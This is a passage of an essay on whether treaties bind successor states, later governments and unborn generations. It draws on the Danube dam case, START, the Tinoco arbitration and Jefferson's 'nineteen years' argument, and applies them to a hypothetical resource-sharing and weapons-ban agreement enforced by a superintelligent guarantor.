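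Few states have joined the Convention. It needed only fifteen members to enter into force, and getting them took eighteen years. The Dutch government's treaty database lists 23 parties, most recently Brazil in 2019 (Verdragenbank, *Vienna Convention on succession of States in respect of treaties*). None is a permanent member of the Security Council, and eleven came out of the break-up of Yugoslavia, the Soviet Union or Czechoslovakia, so nearly half had a recent succession to sort out. Unless states agree otherwise, the Convention covers only successions after November 1996, so it missed those three break-ups. States outside the Convention have to work out which of its rules are customary law, and the International Court of Justice had a chance to decide this in a dispute over a dam.

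### A dam on the Danube

In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build and run two dams on the Danube as equal partners, one at Gabčíkovo on the Czechoslovak side and one downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary stopped work in 1989 after intense criticism at home, and in May 1992 it announced that the treaty was over. Czechoslovakia built a substitute on its own land and diverted 80% to 90% of the river into its canal that October, ten weeks before the country ceased to exist.

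Hungary argued in court that even if its own attempt to terminate the treaty had failed, the treaty ended when Czechoslovakia ceased to exist. It said a two-party treaty cannot continue after one party disappears unless the other accepts a replacement, and Hungary had refused to accept Slovakia. Hungary had never joined the 1978 Convention and denied that automatic succession was customary law. It also described the treaty as simply a joint investment. Slovakia replied that treaties generally continue when a state dissolves, and that this treaty was in any case tied to the territory.

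The International Court of Justice, in *Case Concerning the Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)* (1997), held by twelve votes to three that Slovakia had been a party to the treaty since 1 January 1993. The judges relied on article 12, which they held to be customary law, and declined to decide whether article 34, the general continuity rule, is also customary. The treaty provided for one indivisible system of works on particular stretches of the two countries' land. It also moved the main shipping lane of an international river into a canal, which affected other countries' ships. Its rights and duties therefore attached to those parts of the Danube, and Slovakia acquired them with its bank of the river.

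The International Court of Justice acknowledged that the wording of Article 12 seemed to favour Hungary, because it protects rights and obligations without mentioning the treaty that created them. The judges answered that the drafters chose this wording because many old boundary treaties had expired while the boundaries remained, and that a treaty still in force would bind the successor. That may be right, but it means that a treaty with a territorial core also binds the successor to its commercial clauses.

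It was the surviving party, not the new state, that tried to use the break-up as an exit. If A splits, B may be just as eager to claim that the agreement has lapsed. The Czech Republic, meanwhile, dropped out of the matter altogether. Hungary and Slovakia had agreed that Slovakia was the sole successor for the project, and the Court ordered it to compensate Hungary for a diversion that Czechoslovakia had begun. (Hungary had to pay Slovakia for abandoning the works.)

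The judgment settled who was a party and left most of the rest to negotiation. The two governments had until 25 March 1998 to sign an agreement on carrying it out, but they missed the date because Hungary wanted more time to study the terms, according to The Slovak Spectator's *Gabčíkovo dam dispute drags on* (1998). Slovakia asked for a further judgment that September and dropped the request only in 2017, when both states kept the right to return to the Court (International Court of Justice, *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros Project (Hungary/Slovakia)*, 2017). Nagy (2022), in *Buds to Blossom Later*, complained that Slovakia still had full control of the works and paid Hungary nothing for its share of the water power. He had been counsel for Hungary, so this is one side's account, though the lack of a settlement is not in doubt.

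Hungary and Slovakia had a draft deal by July 2025, according to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary, Slovakia close to deal on Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros HPP, Hungarian energy minister confirms* (2025). Hungary would give up the Nagymaros dam and accept the 1992 diversion in return for more water and cheap electricity. When drought struck in August 2026, Hungary asked for more water. ta3's *Nízky Dunaj vyvoláva spor* (2026) reported that Slovakia refused to go above 400 cubic metres per second, a flow its environment minister called an international obligation. That figure comes from a 1995 agreement that the two states meant to be temporary. Slovakia did promise to maintain the flow and to give Hungary priority for extra water if rain reached Slovakia first, according to Rádio RSI English's *Slovakia Continues Water Support for Hungary*.

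### The Soviet Union's missiles

The Soviet Union and the United States signed START, a treaty to cut long-range nuclear weapons, in July 1991. The Soviet Union dissolved that December, before either side had ratified it. Its long-range missiles and bombers were now in Russia, Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus.

Other states treated Russia as the continuation of the Soviet Union. Eleven former republics agreed to support its taking over the Soviet seat at the United Nations, President Boris Yeltsin wrote to the organisation that Russia would honour Soviet obligations, and no state objected. Russia's size did not guarantee this result. Serbia and Montenegro claimed to continue Yugoslavia on similar grounds, but the United Nations rejected the claim in 1992, and their state joined as a new member in 2000. The other Yugoslav republics had contested the claim, whereas most of the Soviet ones had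 agreed to Russia's. These cases give a guarantor no objective test of which state is the old one, because the outcomes depended heavily on the neighbours' consent.

Treating Russia as the continuing state was not enough to save START, because a treaty that bound only Russia would have left out the missiles in Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine. But if all four countries had replaced the Soviet Union for every purpose, the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have had four nuclear powers in place of the Soviet Union. The 1978 Convention would not have helped even if it had applied, because article 34 carries over only treaties already in force, and START was not yet in force when the Soviet Union dissolved.

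The Lisbon Protocol, which the United States and the four states signed in May 1992, solved this by assigning the Soviet Union's place in the two treaties to different sets of states. All four states took on the Soviet duties under START. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also promised to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty as states without nuclear weapons, which left Russia as the only nuclear power among them.

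In November 1993 Ukraine's parliament ratified START with conditions that rejected the promise to give up all the weapons. It dropped those conditions only after Russia and the United States had offered reactor fuel, money and assurances about Ukraine's security. START came into force in December 1994, the same day Russia, the United States and Britain signed a memorandum promising to respect Ukraine's borders. The last warheads left Ukraine in 1996. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale invasion in 2022.

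Moscow had controlled the launch codes throughout, so Ukraine gave up less than a working arsenal. But it could not get the weapons back, and nobody enforced the assurances it received in exchange. Ukraine, as the successor state, would have gained the most from a guarantor. A guarantor might also have shortened the three years of bargaining, since Ukraine held out partly because it doubted what it was offered.

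The republics also had to divide what they could not each inherit in full. At Tashkent in May 1992, eight of them divided the Soviet quota of tanks, artillery and aircraft set by a separate treaty on conventional forces in Europe. A ban is simpler to inherit than a quota, and the agreement between A and B contains both.

### Splitting state A

Suppose A and B have agreed to share equally whatever their territories produce, and not to build the banned weapons. (Developer D is left out to keep the sums simple.) A's territory produces 8,000 units a year and B's produces 2,000, so A gives B 3,000 and each ends up with 5,000. A divides its 5,000 equally among its citizens. A then splits into North and South. North has 70% of A's people but produces only 2,000 units, while South has 30% of the people and most of the data centres, and produces 6,000.

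| Situation | North | South | B | Who is under the ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the split | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 | A and B |
| Clean slate for South | 2,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 | North and B |
| Continuity, with A's share divided by population | 3,500 | 1,500 | 5,000 | North, South and B |

Under the clean slate rule, South keeps everything it produces. North, as the continuing state, still shares evenly with B, but they have only 4,000 units between them. If both halves count as new states, B has no partner left, so the ban binds nobody and each of the three keeps its own output, which happens to give the same amounts.

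The two halves together now have 8,000 units instead of 5,000, and they would gain those 3,000 even if they split on friendly terms. A could divide itself on paper, run both halves from the same capital, send some of South's money north and build the weapons in South. A guarantor could perhaps detect a sham, but a sincere secession would bring the halves the same gain and B the same loss. B would be foolish to sign a permanent agreement on those terms.

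Continuity works easily for the ban, because two states can obey a prohibition as readily as one. But North and South cannot each inherit A's right to half of everything, because together they would claim the whole 10,000 and leave B with nothing. They have to divide A's 5,000, and article 34 gives no formula for doing so. South would get 1,500 if they divided it by population, 2,500 if they divided it equally, or 3,750 if they divided it by output. The founders should choose a formula before anyone knows where a border might run. They should not give every state an equal share of the total, because A could then split to raise its side's portion from a half to two thirds, and B would split in reply. A's vote over any changes to the guarantor must also be divided, or North and South will each hold a veto where A held one.

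The best thing about continuity with a division by population is that nobody in this example gains or loses by splitting. The objection is that South must hand over 4,500 of its 6,000 units every year for ever, under a bargain that it never made as a state and that its people cannot vote to leave.

Another rule that seems fair is to ask each part for fresh consent. Its effect depends on what happens if South refuses. If refusal frees South from the agreement, South can keep 6,000 units, and it will sign only for something worth more to it than the 4,500 it would give up, such as protection from North. This is the same as the clean slate rule, except that South is also invited to sign. If the old terms apply until South accepts new ones, its consent is a formality, because B has no reason to offer it more than 1,500.

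The Lisbon Protocol suggests treating the two duties separately. The ban could bind both halves from the first day, since B's safety depends on it and South keeps all its output while it obeys. The share could then be open to renegotiation. A and B could also make the ban more likely to survive a split by attaching it to land. In 1920, jurists advising the League of Nations concluded that newly independent Finland had to respect Russia's 1856 promise not to fortify the Åland Islands. A ban on certain weapons at named sites in A would probably pass to South in the same way. A right to share an asteroid's wealth would not, because that wealth belongs to no part of A. South could also point to article 13, which preserves every people's permanent sovereignty over its natural resources.

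Mergers and transfers of land open other gaps. If A unites with a neighbour that never signed, article 31 normally confines A's treaties to A's old territory, so the new state could build the weapons on the other side of the former border. A could also cede the province with its weapons laboratories to a friendly state that hasn't signed, since article 15 ends A's treaties there. The founders could close both gaps by requiring any state that unites with a party, or takes land from one, to accept the ban first. Unlike South, such a state has a free choice, because it can decline the merger or the land.

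If A and B merged, the resource deal would end, because a state cannot owe itself anything. The ban would also lapse, even though other countries may have relied on it for their safety.

### What self-determination implies

Self-determination is the right of a people to choose its own political status, and it is the main reason for giving colonies a clean slate. It does not obviously free South from the agreement, because South's right to leave A is a claim against A, and B negotiated in good faith and made concessions of its own. But if the guarantor enforces every old term forever, South will be independent in name and still not control most of what it produces.

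A new state's claim to a clean slate should depend more on whether its people had a real say when the old state made the agreement than on whether it was a colony. The judges in the Danube case noted that Slovakia's own government had passed resolutions supporting the 1977 treaty before Czechoslovakia signed it, though they drew no legal conclusion from this. South has a weak claim if its voters helped elect the legislature that ratified the agreement, and a strong one if A ruled it by force. In the second case, a guarantor that keeps collecting from South is holding it to an agreement its former ruler made.

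This test is harder to apply than the Convention's, since someone has to judge how free an election was, perhaps decades afterwards. The founders could make that easier by recording the original ratification vote district by district. A region that had voted heavily against the agreement, or had no vote, could then reopen the resource terms if it later became independent, while the ban stayed in force. The right to reopen the terms would give discontented regions some reason to secede, but a much weaker one than an automatic right to keep 6,000 units.

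### Leaving it to negotiation

When West Germany absorbed East Germany in 1990, it extended its own treaties to the east and discussed East Germany's treaties with each partner. Most of the East German treaties lapsed. Bargaining lets states tailor the outcome to the case, as they did in the Lisbon Protocol. No general rule written in advance would have produced the protocol's arrangement.

A guarantor would favour one side during the talks whether it enforced the old terms or suspended them. If it collects South's 4,500 units, B can wait indefinitely, and if it doesn't, South can. The Danube dispute was similar. Slovakia held the canal while the temporary flow of 1995 became the standard that both governments still cited in 2026.

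The guarantor could instead hold the disputed 4,500 units in trust until the parties agree. Until then, North and B would have 2,000 units each and South would have 1,500. Each amount is the worse of that party's two outcomes in the table, so all three would have a reason to settle. South could fairly complain that the guarantor had impounded most of its output without its consent, but it would at least have a chance of getting some of it back.

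A deadline would upset the balance if everyone knew what would happen after it. If continuity applied after five years, B would just wait. The founders could send unresolved cases to an arbitrator with discretion over the share, so that neither side could count on winning by delay. They would then have to agree on who appoints the arbitrator once an original party no longer exists.

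## Can a government bind the governments that follow it?

States seldom break up, but their governments change every few years. When only the government changes, international law treats the state as the same legal person. The new government takes over every promise the old one made in the state's name, whether the old one lost an election or was overthrown.

Under international law, a treaty binds a country's later governments. Many countries' constitutions seem to contradict this, because they let a legislature pass almost any law except one that its successors cannot repeal. Both rules can hold today because a government can abandon a treaty under its own law and accept the consequences abroad. A superintelligence that enforced the treaty would remove that option.

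### The Tinoco arbitration

In January 1917 Federico Tinoco, Costa Rica's secretary of war, used the army to overthrow the president. He then won an election by about 61,000 votes to 259, introduced a new constitution and governed until August 1919, when he left for Europe. The government that followed restored the old constitution and annulled all his regime's contracts with private parties. This hurt two British-owned companies. The Royal Bank of Canada held 998,000 colones in irregular banknotes from Tinoco's last months, and an oil company held the right to prospect in half the country and exploit what it found for fifty years.

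Britain took up their claims, and the two governments asked William Howard Taft, the chief justice of the United States, to decide. His award, which the United Nations publishes as *Aguilar-Amory and Royal Bank of Canada claims* (1923), is still the standard authority on the subject. Costa Rica argued that Tinoco's regime had violated the constitution and that Britain itself had never recognised it. Taft answered that if only a constitutional government could bind a state, no revolution could produce a government. He based his decision on control, and Tinoco had run the whole country for two years without a rival. Taft gave little weight to Britain's refusal to recognise Tinoco, since it probably followed an American policy that objected to how he had taken power, not to whether he held it. He also held that Costa Rica could not cancel the obligations by passing a statute.

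Yet both companies largely lost. Taft asked whether each claim would have been valid against Tinoco's own government. Under Tinoco's constitution, only the full Congress could grant the tax exemptions in the oil contract, but just one chamber had approved the contract. The bank had paid $200,000 to Tinoco and his brother as they prepared to flee, half of it disguised as four years' advance salary and expenses for a diplomatic post in Italy. The bank knew the money was not for any public purpose, and it received only a mortgage on the brother's estate.

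A successor government therefore inherits its predecessor's legal defences as well as its debts. A guarantor could apply this rule quite easily by working out what the state owed the day before the old government fell and holding the new one to that.

### Legislatures that cannot tie their successors

Entrenchment means making a rule hard or impossible for later decision-makers to repeal. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone, whom Posner and Vermeule (2002) quote in *Legislative Entrenchment*, argued that a sovereign parliament cannot do this. A legislature "acknowledges no superior upon earth", and an earlier parliament that could bind the present one would be its superior.

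The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart showed in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that sovereignty alone doesn't prevent a parliament from binding its successors. A parliament with "continuing" sovereignty has full power at every moment, so it can never give any away, while one with "self-embracing" sovereignty can use its full power on itself and permanently give some up. Hart compared these to two coherent ideas of an omnipotent God, one who can never lose any power and one who can choose to. He thought Britain had the continuing kind, but only because its courts and officials accepted that rule, and they could have accepted the other.

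A treaty mostly changes what a continuing parliament's successors owe if they reverse a policy, not whether they can reverse it. The United States Congress can pass a law that contradicts a treaty, and American courts will apply the law, but the country still owes the other party what it promised. Posner and Vermeule give membership of the European Community as an example of a government entrenching policies its successors might dislike. Britain nonetheless left the European Union in 2020. Its Parliament repealed the law that had brought it in, its government gave the notice the treaties required, and the country agreed to pay tens of billions of pounds towards earlier commitments.

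Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties normally bars a state from leaving a treaty that has no exit clause, unless the parties meant to allow it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to leave. Article 62 lets a state out after a fundamental change of circumstances, but only if the parties did not foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what they still have to do. Hungary made this argument in the Danube case, citing the fall of communism among other changes, but the International Court of Justice rejected it. A change of government through an ordinary election is even less likely to qualify.

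### What a guarantor takes away

Suppose A has promised to run a joint research station that costs it 100 units a year and is worth 40 to B. A's new government wants to close it. If the remedy for breach is damages, A closes the station, pays B 40 and saves 60. If the guarantor insists on performance, A has to buy B's consent to the closure, and B can ask for up to 100.

The guarantor could enforce damages instead, which would leave later governments some freedom. This would work for the research station but not for the two most important promises in the agreement between A and B. If A stops handing over B's share of resources, A would owe damages equal to that share, so it would save nothing. If A builds the banned weapons, damages may not help, because B may no longer exist to receive them.

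A government that defaults on a large promise today often loses less than it would if it had to pay full damages. New governments get much of their freedom from that difference, and B will want a guarantor in order to eliminate it. With a guarantor in place, A's voters could elect a party that had campaigned on stopping the payments, and the payments would still continue.

The two governments in office can still release each other at any time, since article 54 lets the parties to a treaty end it if they all consent. But A cannot leave without B's consent, and B has little reason to give up 3,000 units a year just because A has changed its mind.

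### Ulysses and the rowers

Defenders of binding commitments often begin with Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens without steering onto the rocks. He told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore his orders until the ship was past. Many writers have described constitutions similarly, as a people's protection against its own predictable mistakes.

The political theorist Jon Elster did much to popularise the comparison between constitutions and Ulysses having himself tied to the mast, but he later came to doubt it. In the preface to *Ulysses Unbound* (2000), he credits the historian Jens Arup Seip with telling him that in politics people never try to bind themselves, "only to bind others". Elster found this too stark but closer to the truth than his earlier view. He noted that Ulysses also constrained his rowers, by putting wax in their ears.

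Seip's remark applies all too well to a guarantor. Suppose A's president expects to lose the next election and wants to make her tax policy permanent. B doesn't care about A's taxes, but for a small payment it will agree to a clause that fixes them, so the opposition can never change them. Levinson and Sachs (2015) write that politicians can entrench a policy by moving it to other decision-makers, including international bodies. The guarantor could defend against this by refusing to enforce a clause against A unless B would lose something if A dropped it. It would then enforce a weapons ban but not the tax clause. Some clauses would be hard to classify, though, and B could claim an interest it doesn't have.

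Jeremy Waldron, a legal philosopher, developed a related objection in *Precommitment and Disagreement* (1998). When a majority entrenches its opinion, the people it restrains are mostly its opponents, who disagreed all along and may be right. Even a real change of mind need not be a lapse. Waldron imagined a woman torn between faith and doubt who, on a day of faith, locks up her books on theology and tells a friend never to return the key. If she asks for it later, the friend who refuses is taking one side of an argument she is still having with herself. (What one person can sign away on behalf of their later self is a separate problem.)

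In an essay also called *Ulysses Unbound*, the political scientist Krzysztof Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The question is easy in the story because everyone knows what the Sirens do, and the ropes come off within hours. A guarantor faces the same question with neither advantage. It has an order from A's old government and a contrary order from the new one, and nothing shows that the voters who chose the new government had lost their judgment as Ulysses did.

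The Ulysses story is a better argument for delaying a country's exit than for forbidding it. The guarantor could require that a decision to leave survive two elections, say five years apart. A panic after a terrorist attack would probably fade in that time, but a settled change of opinion would not. But a country with good reasons to leave would have to wait as long as one with bad reasons.

Spinoza, whom Elster also quotes in *Ulysses Unbound*, gave the older example of the Persian kings, who could not repeal their own laws. He was citing the Book of Daniel. To trap Daniel, courtiers trick King Darius into signing a thirty-day ban on praying to anyone but him. The king sees the trick and spends the day looking for a way around his decree, but he has to send Daniel to the lions. The law was temporary and Darius had signed it himself, but he still would have benefited from an ordinary power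 to repeal it.

Stephen Holmes gives a better argument for binding successors in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy* (1988). People cannot decide anything together without a procedure for deciding, and if the procedure is always open to dispute, they never get to the decision itself. Holmes compares constitutions to rules of grammar, which limit how people say things but also make it possible to say them. Constitutional rules likewise take a little freedom from a later majority but allow it to act as a majority at all.

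Holmes's reasoning supports some permanent rules for A and B, such as how each country ratifies a change, or that neither may settle a dispute by force. It doesn't support a fixed division of resources, because later governments could make decisions well without one. Even for procedures, it shows only that they should be hard to change. If a voting rule turns out to be badly designed and the guarantor never allows amendments, no later majority can fix it.

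The dissertation *Ulysses Rebound* rejects an assumption that both camps share, that a real commitment must be self-imposed. If the dissertation is right, a commitment can be real even when a majority imposed it on its opponents. But this argument is of limited use to a guarantor, which justifies its power over the parties by enforcing only what they chose.

### Bicycles, gravel and entrenched law

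Posner and Vermeule think legislatures should be free to entrench ordinary laws. Their example is a statute that bans bicycles in a park and requires a two-thirds majority to repeal the ban. A simple majority might try to repeal the two-thirds rule first and then the ban, but the drafters can prevent this by requiring a two-thirds majority to repeal the rule too. Opponents could also evade the law without repealing it, for instance by closing the park and reopening it as a "recreational area". Posner and Vermeule reply that courts deal with that kind of evasion all the time. A superintelligent guarantor would presumably deal with it better than any court.

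They also point out that lenders may charge a government less if entrenchment makes it hard for its successors to repudiate the debt, and that entrenchment can let a country convince its rivals that it will keep up a military budget.

Their main argument is that every government already constrains its successors. Suppose a city council replaces the park's concrete paths with gravel. A later majority that wants to allow bicycles has to pay for new concrete, just as it would have to find extra votes to repeal an entrenched ban on bicycles. They argue that if the first constraint is acceptable, the second should be too. They accept that a reckless majority could entrench something terrible. But it could also give away the treasury or abolish the army, and nobody proposes to take those powers away.

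This is persuasive about parks, but it depends on reversal being possible, even if difficult. A later council can lay new concrete, and Posner and Vermeule note that a constitutional amendment could override an entrenched statute. A government bound by a perfect guarantor has no comparable way to reverse its commitment. Posner and Vermeule argue only that a later legislature would be acting illegally if it violated an entrenched law, and they take no position on whether courts should enforce such laws against it. Someone could accept their argument and still object to a machine that makes the violation impossible.

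Constitutions already restrain powerful majorities without a superintelligence to enforce them. In *Parchment and Politics*, Levinson (2011) sets out to explain how political arrangements become entrenched against opposition and change. Part of the explanation is surely that people make plans around a constitution, and that enough powerful groups would rather keep it than fight over a new one. A constitution that loses all of that support usually falls, so the need for support is a crude test of whether the living still accept it. A superintelligence that enforced an agreement would let it survive without that support.

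### Debts that should lapse with the regime

The main argument that some commitments should end with the government that made them comes from the doctrine of odious debt. The jurist Alexander Sack, who gave the doctrine its classic statement in 1927, argued that a people need not repay a loan if a despotic regime took it out without their consent and used it against their interests, and the lender knew this. Taft's ruling against the Royal Bank comes close to this doctrine, but it was based on the private use of the money and the bank's knowledge of that use, not on Tinoco being a dictator.

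States have never accepted the doctrine of odious debt as a general rule. New governments usually negotiate with their creditors instead. Iraq did so after 2003, and its main creditors cancelled most of the debt from Saddam Hussein's time without deciding whether it was odious.

A guarantor that enforced every loan would help dictators borrow. Suppose lenders think there is a 30% chance that a regime will fall and its successor will repay nothing. To break even, they must charge about 43% interest. If the guarantor will collect from whoever governs next, they can lend at close to zero interest, and the regime's opponents, once in power, will have to repay the money used to repress them. If the guarantor announced in advance that such loans would become void when the regime fell, lenders would stay away.

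Treaties are harder, because other countries need to make peace with dictators too. If every promise a despot makes ends with his rule, B cannot safely disarm in return for one. Sack's tests suggest a way to divide the agreement. A ban on weapons that binds both sides probably serves A's people whoever signed it, so it should remain in force. A promise of A's mineral revenue in exchange for surveillance equipment should lapse. This division is harder to justify when one promise was made in return for the other, for example if B accepted the weapons ban only to get the minerals. Cancelling only the mineral promise would then punish B for dealing with the only government A had, so B should at least be able to ask for new terms.

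Consent is also hard to judge afterwards. Tinoco's election looks fraudulent from the numbers, but the official report that called for his prosecution admitted, "sad to relate", that the country had applauded. A guarantor could do better by assessing each regime at the time of signing and publishing the result, so that B knows what kind of government it is dealing with. But quite a few of the governments that have to agree to build the guarantor would refuse if it were going to judge them.

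### Exit clauses

Most large treaties avoid these problems by letting a government leave. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed nine arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none sets out conditions for ending the whole treaty once it has achieved its purpose. Their exit provisions mainly cover a single state that wants to leave early.

| Treaty | How a state may leave | Who has used it |
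|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years' notice after a minimum term, with no reason needed | Japan |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Notice citing extraordinary events | North Korea, though many states reject its withdrawal |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Notice citing extraordinary events | United States |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months' notice citing extraordinary events | Nobody |
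| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year's notice after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (2017) | Twelve months' notice, but not during an armed conflict | Nobody |

"Extraordinary events" is vague, and the North Korean case shows that states can disagree about what it covers. A guarantor would have to settle whether a withdrawal is valid. If it accepts the departing government's word, any government can leave after the notice period. If it judges for itself, the departing government no longer decides what threatens its own country's supreme interests.

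Finke's July 2026 paper examines an agreement between the NATO countries and China to cap the computing power used to train AI. It grades seven possible conditions for raising the cap by how accurately each tracks the real danger, how easily the parties can verify it, how much sovereignty it leaves them and whether it has worked before. No condition does well on all four. A fixed time limit is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is a poor guide to whether AI has become safe. Progress in preparedness, meaning safety research and society's ability to cope with AI, is the only condition that rates high on accuracy, but nobody yet knows how to define how much progress is enough.

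Finke therefore recommends postponing the definition. The cap would apply for five years while a new organisation proposed conditions for relaxing it. These conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe damage to society. If the parties could not agree on them by the end of the five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let it expire. A state could withdraw on four months' notice after extraordinary events. The proposal follows the model of the 1985 ozone convention, which committed states to research and led to binding limits two years later, except that here the limits would start at once.

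The plan is vulnerable in its fifth year because extending the cap requires agreement. A country that wants to race can reject every proposed condition and wait for the cap to expire. Finke suggests letting a subset of the parties approve the next phase, but this would help only if the subset excludes the country that wants to race.

Finke assumes that no party can shut down another's AI projects and that reputation is the main reason to comply. Under those assumptions, a withdrawal clause serves partly to reduce cheating, since a government with no legal way out is more likely to cheat. If a guarantor prevents cheating, the clause is no longer needed to keep the peace. It would then be there for the sake of later governments, and the stronger parties might see less reason to grant it.

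Finke's other reason for the clause would still apply, because a guarantor of this kind has no authority over countries that never signed. If one of them started building a frontier data centre, members would need to be free of the agreement in time to stay ahead. The four-month notice period is based on the fastest construction of such a data centre so far. But the members who remain want long notice, so that a departing rival cannot surprise them. A guarantor could meet both needs by requiring four months' notice when it confirms that an outsider is catching up and several years' notice in every other case.

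### Expiry, review and renegotiation

The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 takes a milder approach. After thirty years, any state with a vote could call a conference to review the treaty, which stayed in force in the meantime. If a conference approved a change that did not come into force within two years, any party could give notice to leave. Nobody knew in 1959 what Antarctica's resources would be worth, and Forethought suggests that the review clause may have made the treaty possible. No state has called the conference, and in 1991 the members agreed to ban mining instead.

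A review of this kind lets later governments reopen the terms without giving anyone a deadline to exploit. But the old terms continue if the conference fails, so whoever benefits from them can block every change.

Forethought also considers staged renegotiation, in which A and B would first divide only the resources they could use within about twenty years and bargain over the rest later. Each government would then bind fewer of its successors, but the new terms would favour whichever side had become stronger.

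The earlier example of two powers dividing 10,000 units gives a rough idea of the loss. Suppose the two sides divide the whole amount at renewal, and by then one of them would probably win an all-out race, though nobody yet knows which. Suppose also that they split the gains from avoiding the race equally.

| Stronger side's chance of winning at renewal | Stronger side gets | Weaker side gets | What the prospect is worth to each side today |
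|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 90% | 6,990 | 3,010 | 4,590 |
| 99% | 9,560 | 440 | 2,050 |

A moderate shift in power loses only about 8% of the value of a permanent even split, while an extreme one loses more than half. These figures also leave out the resources the two sides would use to get ahead before the deadline, and the chance that one of them gets far enough ahead to stop bargaining. James Madison described a domestic version of this problem in a 1790 letter quoted by Posner and Vermeule. He warned that if laws expired on a fixed date, "the most violent struggles" would follow between those who wanted to revive them and those who wanted to change them.

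With a rolling term instead of a fixed one, the agreement's end date would move each year to twenty years ahead unless one side gave notice. A government that wanted to leave would therefore free its successors but remain bound itself. This would discourage leaving on impulse and give the other side two decades to prepare.

The guarantor could also limit the race by keeping the ban on weapons and on seizing resources by force in place while the shares come up for renewal. If talks failed, the stronger side could keep what it produced but not take what the other had. The ban would bind every later government, but it is close to the kind of rule Holmes defends because it lets them settle everything else by negotiation.

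## Can an agreement bind people who are not yet born?

When A's next government takes office, nearly everyone it governs will have been alive when the previous government signed the agreement, and most of the adults could have voted for or against that government. A century later, almost all of those people will be dead, and the guarantor will be enforcing the agreement against people who had no say in it because they had not been born.

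### Jefferson's nineteen years

Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, raised this problem in a letter to James Madison on 6 September 1789. He started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is the right to use a property and keep what it yields without owning it. Jefferson argued that if a man could leave his land liable for his debts after he died, he could spend several generations' income from it in his own lifetime, and the land would in effect belong to the dead.

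Jefferson argued that when heirs have to pay a dead man's debts, it is only because their society finds the rule convenient. A society has authority over its members and can make such rules, but no one has that authority over a whole generation, so he thought generations relate to each other as independent nations do.

To work out how long a generation's promises may last, Jefferson imagined people who all came of age together at 21 and died together at 55. They could borrow for 34 years when they were 21, but for only one year when they were 54. In a real society people come of age and die every day, so he let each promise last until most of the adults alive when it was made had died. Using the naturalist Buffon's table of the ages at which 23,994 people died, he calculated that half of the adults alive at any time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded to 19 years.

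Jefferson tested the result on an imaginary loan. The French of Louis XV's time borrow money from Genoa and spend it on food and drink. They pay nothing for 19 years, after which France owes 12⅝% a year forever. (That is about 5% a year on the original loan plus 19 years of compounded interest.) The whole cost falls on people who received none of the money, and Jefferson thought they would owe nothing.

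He applied the same limit to laws and constitutions. Enforcing one for longer would be "an act of force, and not of right". He rejected the reply that later people can always repeal what they dislike, because repeal, unlike expiry, needs a majority, and factions, bribery and unequal representation often stop a majority from getting its way.

The agreement between A and B is worse in this respect than anything Jefferson had in mind, because A's later citizens cannot repeal it without B's consent. He also wrote that generations have no umpire between them except the law of nature. A guarantor could act as that umpire, but this would not meet his objection, because it would give the dead the means to bind the living and he denied that they have any right to do so.

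### Madison's reply

Madison answered Jefferson on 4 February 1790. He liked the principle as a curb on unjust burdens, but he thought Jefferson had taken it too far. He argued that the living have a natural claim only to the unimproved earth, and that they owe something in return if they use improvements the dead made. Some debts also buy things that later people need, such as the defeat of an invader. Madison thought the United States had taken on its own debt mainly for posterity.

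Suppose A spends 600 units on a sea wall that will last 60 years. If every generation shares the cost, A pays 10 units a year, ignoring interest. Under Jefferson's rule, A must pay about 32 units a year for 19 years, so the current generation would pay for the whole wall but get less than a third of the benefit, and might well not build it. Madison proposed instead to check that the debts the dead pass on are no larger than the benefits.

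His warning about violent struggles over expiring laws comes from the same letter. He added that property would lose value as each deadline approached, and that a government revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age.

Jefferson let a majority bind everyone else. Madison's most serious objection was that a majority gets this power from an earlier agreement, which must at first have been unanimous. People who come of age later never joined that agreement. Unless their silence counts as assent, a society has to get each newcomer's express agreement or hold a new unanimous vote whenever somebody turns 21.

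Agmon, in *Could Present Laws Legitimately Bind Future Generations?*, finds the same gap in Jefferson's scheme, which leaves out citizens who reach voting age after a renewal as well as those who voted against it. Each renewal comes when half the original voters have died. If the adult population stays the same size, newcomers will have replaced them by then, so just before each renewal about half the adults would be living under laws they had never voted on.

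### When silence counts as consent

David Hume had attacked the idea of tacit assent four decades earlier. In *Of the Original Contract* (1748), he argued that staying in a country shows consent only if a person believes that staying is a choice. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no such choice. Hume compared him to a man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and supposedly accepts the captain's authority because he does not jump into the sea. Hume thought the best case of tacit consent was a foreigner who knows a country's laws and moves there anyway.

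Hume also doubted that each generation could choose its own government. Human generations overlap, so he thought the young must mostly fit into the institutions they find. A new generation could choose for itself if it replaced the previous one all at once, as happens with silkworms and butterflies. He concluded that government needs some foundation besides consent.

Thomas Paine described another way for silence to count as consent. In *The Rights of Man* (1791), he argued that old laws can remain valid, but only because the living could repeal them and don't. People cannot consent in this way to a law that nobody may ever repeal. Paine was replying to the politician Edmund Burke, who had cited a declaration in which the English Parliament, after the revolution of 1688, submitted the people and their posterity to William and Mary "for ever". Paine answered that voters had given that Parliament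 authority over their own government, but that it had assumed authority over their descendants without being given it.

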